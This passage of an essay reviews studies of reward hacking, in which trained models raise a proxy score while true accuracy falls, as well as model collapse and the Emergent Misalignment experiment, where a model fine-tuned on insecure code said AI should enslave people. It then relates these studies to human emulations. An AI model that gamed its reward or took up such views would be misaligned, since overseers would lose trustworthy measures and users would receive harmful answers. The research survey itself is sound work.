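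*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied models trained on scores from a checklist of criteria and tested them on questions unlike those they had trained on. For medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, a loss of about a tenth, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. For science questions, the true score fell 22 points from a peak of 67.5%, a loss of about a third. Both losses are serious, especially if nobody is measuring the true score, but they are much smaller than the loss of nearly everything.

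A legal model did worse in *Better Call Reward* (2026). On 320 test questions graded as correct or incorrect, training changed 141 answers from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The model's answers also grew longer and filled up with citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test had already fallen from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps. The score the model was trained to raise had almost no correlation with accuracy during training. Because this standard was so badly wrong, the case provides little evidence about what happens when a standard is nearly right.

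The most detailed recent study of whether more data helps is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derived a limit on how much a chatbot can gain from a given set of comparisons:

greatest gain ≈ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, p is the chance that a given answer in the data is relevant to the question, and σ is how much answers vary in true quality. K is how far the chatbot may move, measured as the square of Gao's d.

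The part with M arises because a million comparisons can involve at most two million different answers. In the model, nobody has any evidence about other answers, so a search can't reliably do better than finding the best of those two million. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a large collection improves very slowly as the collection grows. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%, and doubling the limit from its value at a thousand would take about a trillion.

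Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best true score the chatbot could reach grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest reward models, a slightly different curve fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact shape of the curve. The formula also implies that letting K grow much beyond ln(pM) adds no reliable gain and risks optimizing for the reward model's errors.

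This result is encouraging for anyone who can choose when to stop the search, because the gains up to that point are real. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that collecting more data will make a learned standard safe for unlimited search. However, the model assumes that answers outside the data provide no information, and the paper does not test it with real human preferences.

Developers can also combine several reward models, in the hope that each will correct for the others' mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that this works better when the models differ from the start of training than when they differ only in the last stage. Even then, it doesn't eliminate the problem, because all the models share some errors, as the many owners of a divided universe might.

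*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two other attempts. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Reward models that reason before scoring do better on ordinary tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a chatbot is optimized to score well. A reward model's accuracy on typical answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work under that optimization.

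### Models that learn from models

All of these experiments intensify the search while keeping the standard fixed, but in a line of descendants the standard changes as each generation learns from the last.

Variety can disappear in this process even if nobody selects against it. Suppose each generation learns about music from 1,000 songs picked at random from the previous generation's, and one song in 1,000 is a sea shanty. The chance that the next generation hears no shanties is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If no one reinvents them or finds an old recording, they never come back. A style that makes up one song in 100 is almost certain to survive the first round, but its share changes at random and may eventually reach zero. On average, the chance that two songs picked at random belong to different styles falls by a thousandth of its value per generation. It drops to 37% of its original value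 after 1,000 generations and to below 1% after 5,000.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found a similar loss in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. The models lost track of rare cases first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much milder when each generation's training data also included a tenth of the original articles.

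Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the old data and added the output of each generation of models to it. Errors then stayed within a limit instead of growing with each generation. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic about correction. For human descendants, the equivalent of the original data might be old books and recordings.

Messages passed along a chain can change systematically as well as by chance. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts to one another, with each model rephrasing, continuing or taking inspiration from what it received. The texts tended to drift towards particular levels of qualities such as positivity and difficulty, and the pull was stronger when the instructions left more freedom. Like competition, such a pull could make separate lines of descendants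 more alike. Chance losses would be less worrying, because different lines would lose different things.

### Whether one value can change alone

Yudkowsky's imaginary minds each lack one thing and are otherwise human. A 2025 experiment raises the question of whether real minds can change in just one respect.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave a language model extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model learned to write flawed code, but it also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. On a set of questions chosen to reveal this behavior, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

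The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model seems to have learned something more general about what sort of assistant would secretly write bad code.

This weakens the assumption that one value can drift without changing the others, but it doesn't clearly support either side. If values are connected, a firm that trained the engineer's copies to tolerate boring work might also make them less kind or less honest. Drift would then do more damage than a comparison of hours of leisure suggests. But connected values would also be easier to monitor, because a change in one might show up in answers about another. A mind with every human value except boredom might also be hard to produce by accident. Most of the model's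 answers to the chosen questions were still acceptable, so a change in one value doesn't reliably change the others.

### How far the comparison extends to emulations

A reward model starts as a rough imitation of what people want, and a search can exploit the gap between the two. An emulation has no such gap at the beginning because it starts as a complete human mind. A person's first copy would see that a picture of static wasn't a face, even if a face detector gave it a high score.

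People also don't usually choose things by searching for whatever most strongly triggers their concept of them. A woman who wants friends doesn't search for the pattern of light and sound that would most strongly convince her brain she had met one, so her concept of friendship could contain errors as odd as CLIP's without those errors ever affecting her life. Copies who could design their own experiences in detail would be less protected, since they might come across such patterns and like them.

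The reward experiments apply more directly to the firm that owns the copies. If it makes 150 variants of the engineer and keeps the one with the best performance rating, it is using the best-of-n method. The rating is a learned standard that was never meant to measure whether the copies still enjoy novelty or love their friends. Gao's curve gives a reason to expect the rating eventually to become a bad guide even to good engineering, but it doesn't show when that would happen with a human mind.

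Retraining is closer to the insecure-code experiment, because the firm would be changing a working mind to alter one habit. But nobody knows whether a human brain would generalise the way the language model did. People can learn to bluff at poker without becoming dishonest at home, perhaps because they understand what the game is for. The purpose of the task apparently made a similar difference to the model when the flawed code was for a class.

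The experiments on repeated learning apply least well to emulations, because software can be copied exactly. Children are more like Shumailov's models, because they learn from what their parents say and do rather than receiving a copy of their parents' minds. But children also learn from their own experience, so they might reinvent something they had never encountered, such as the sea shanty.
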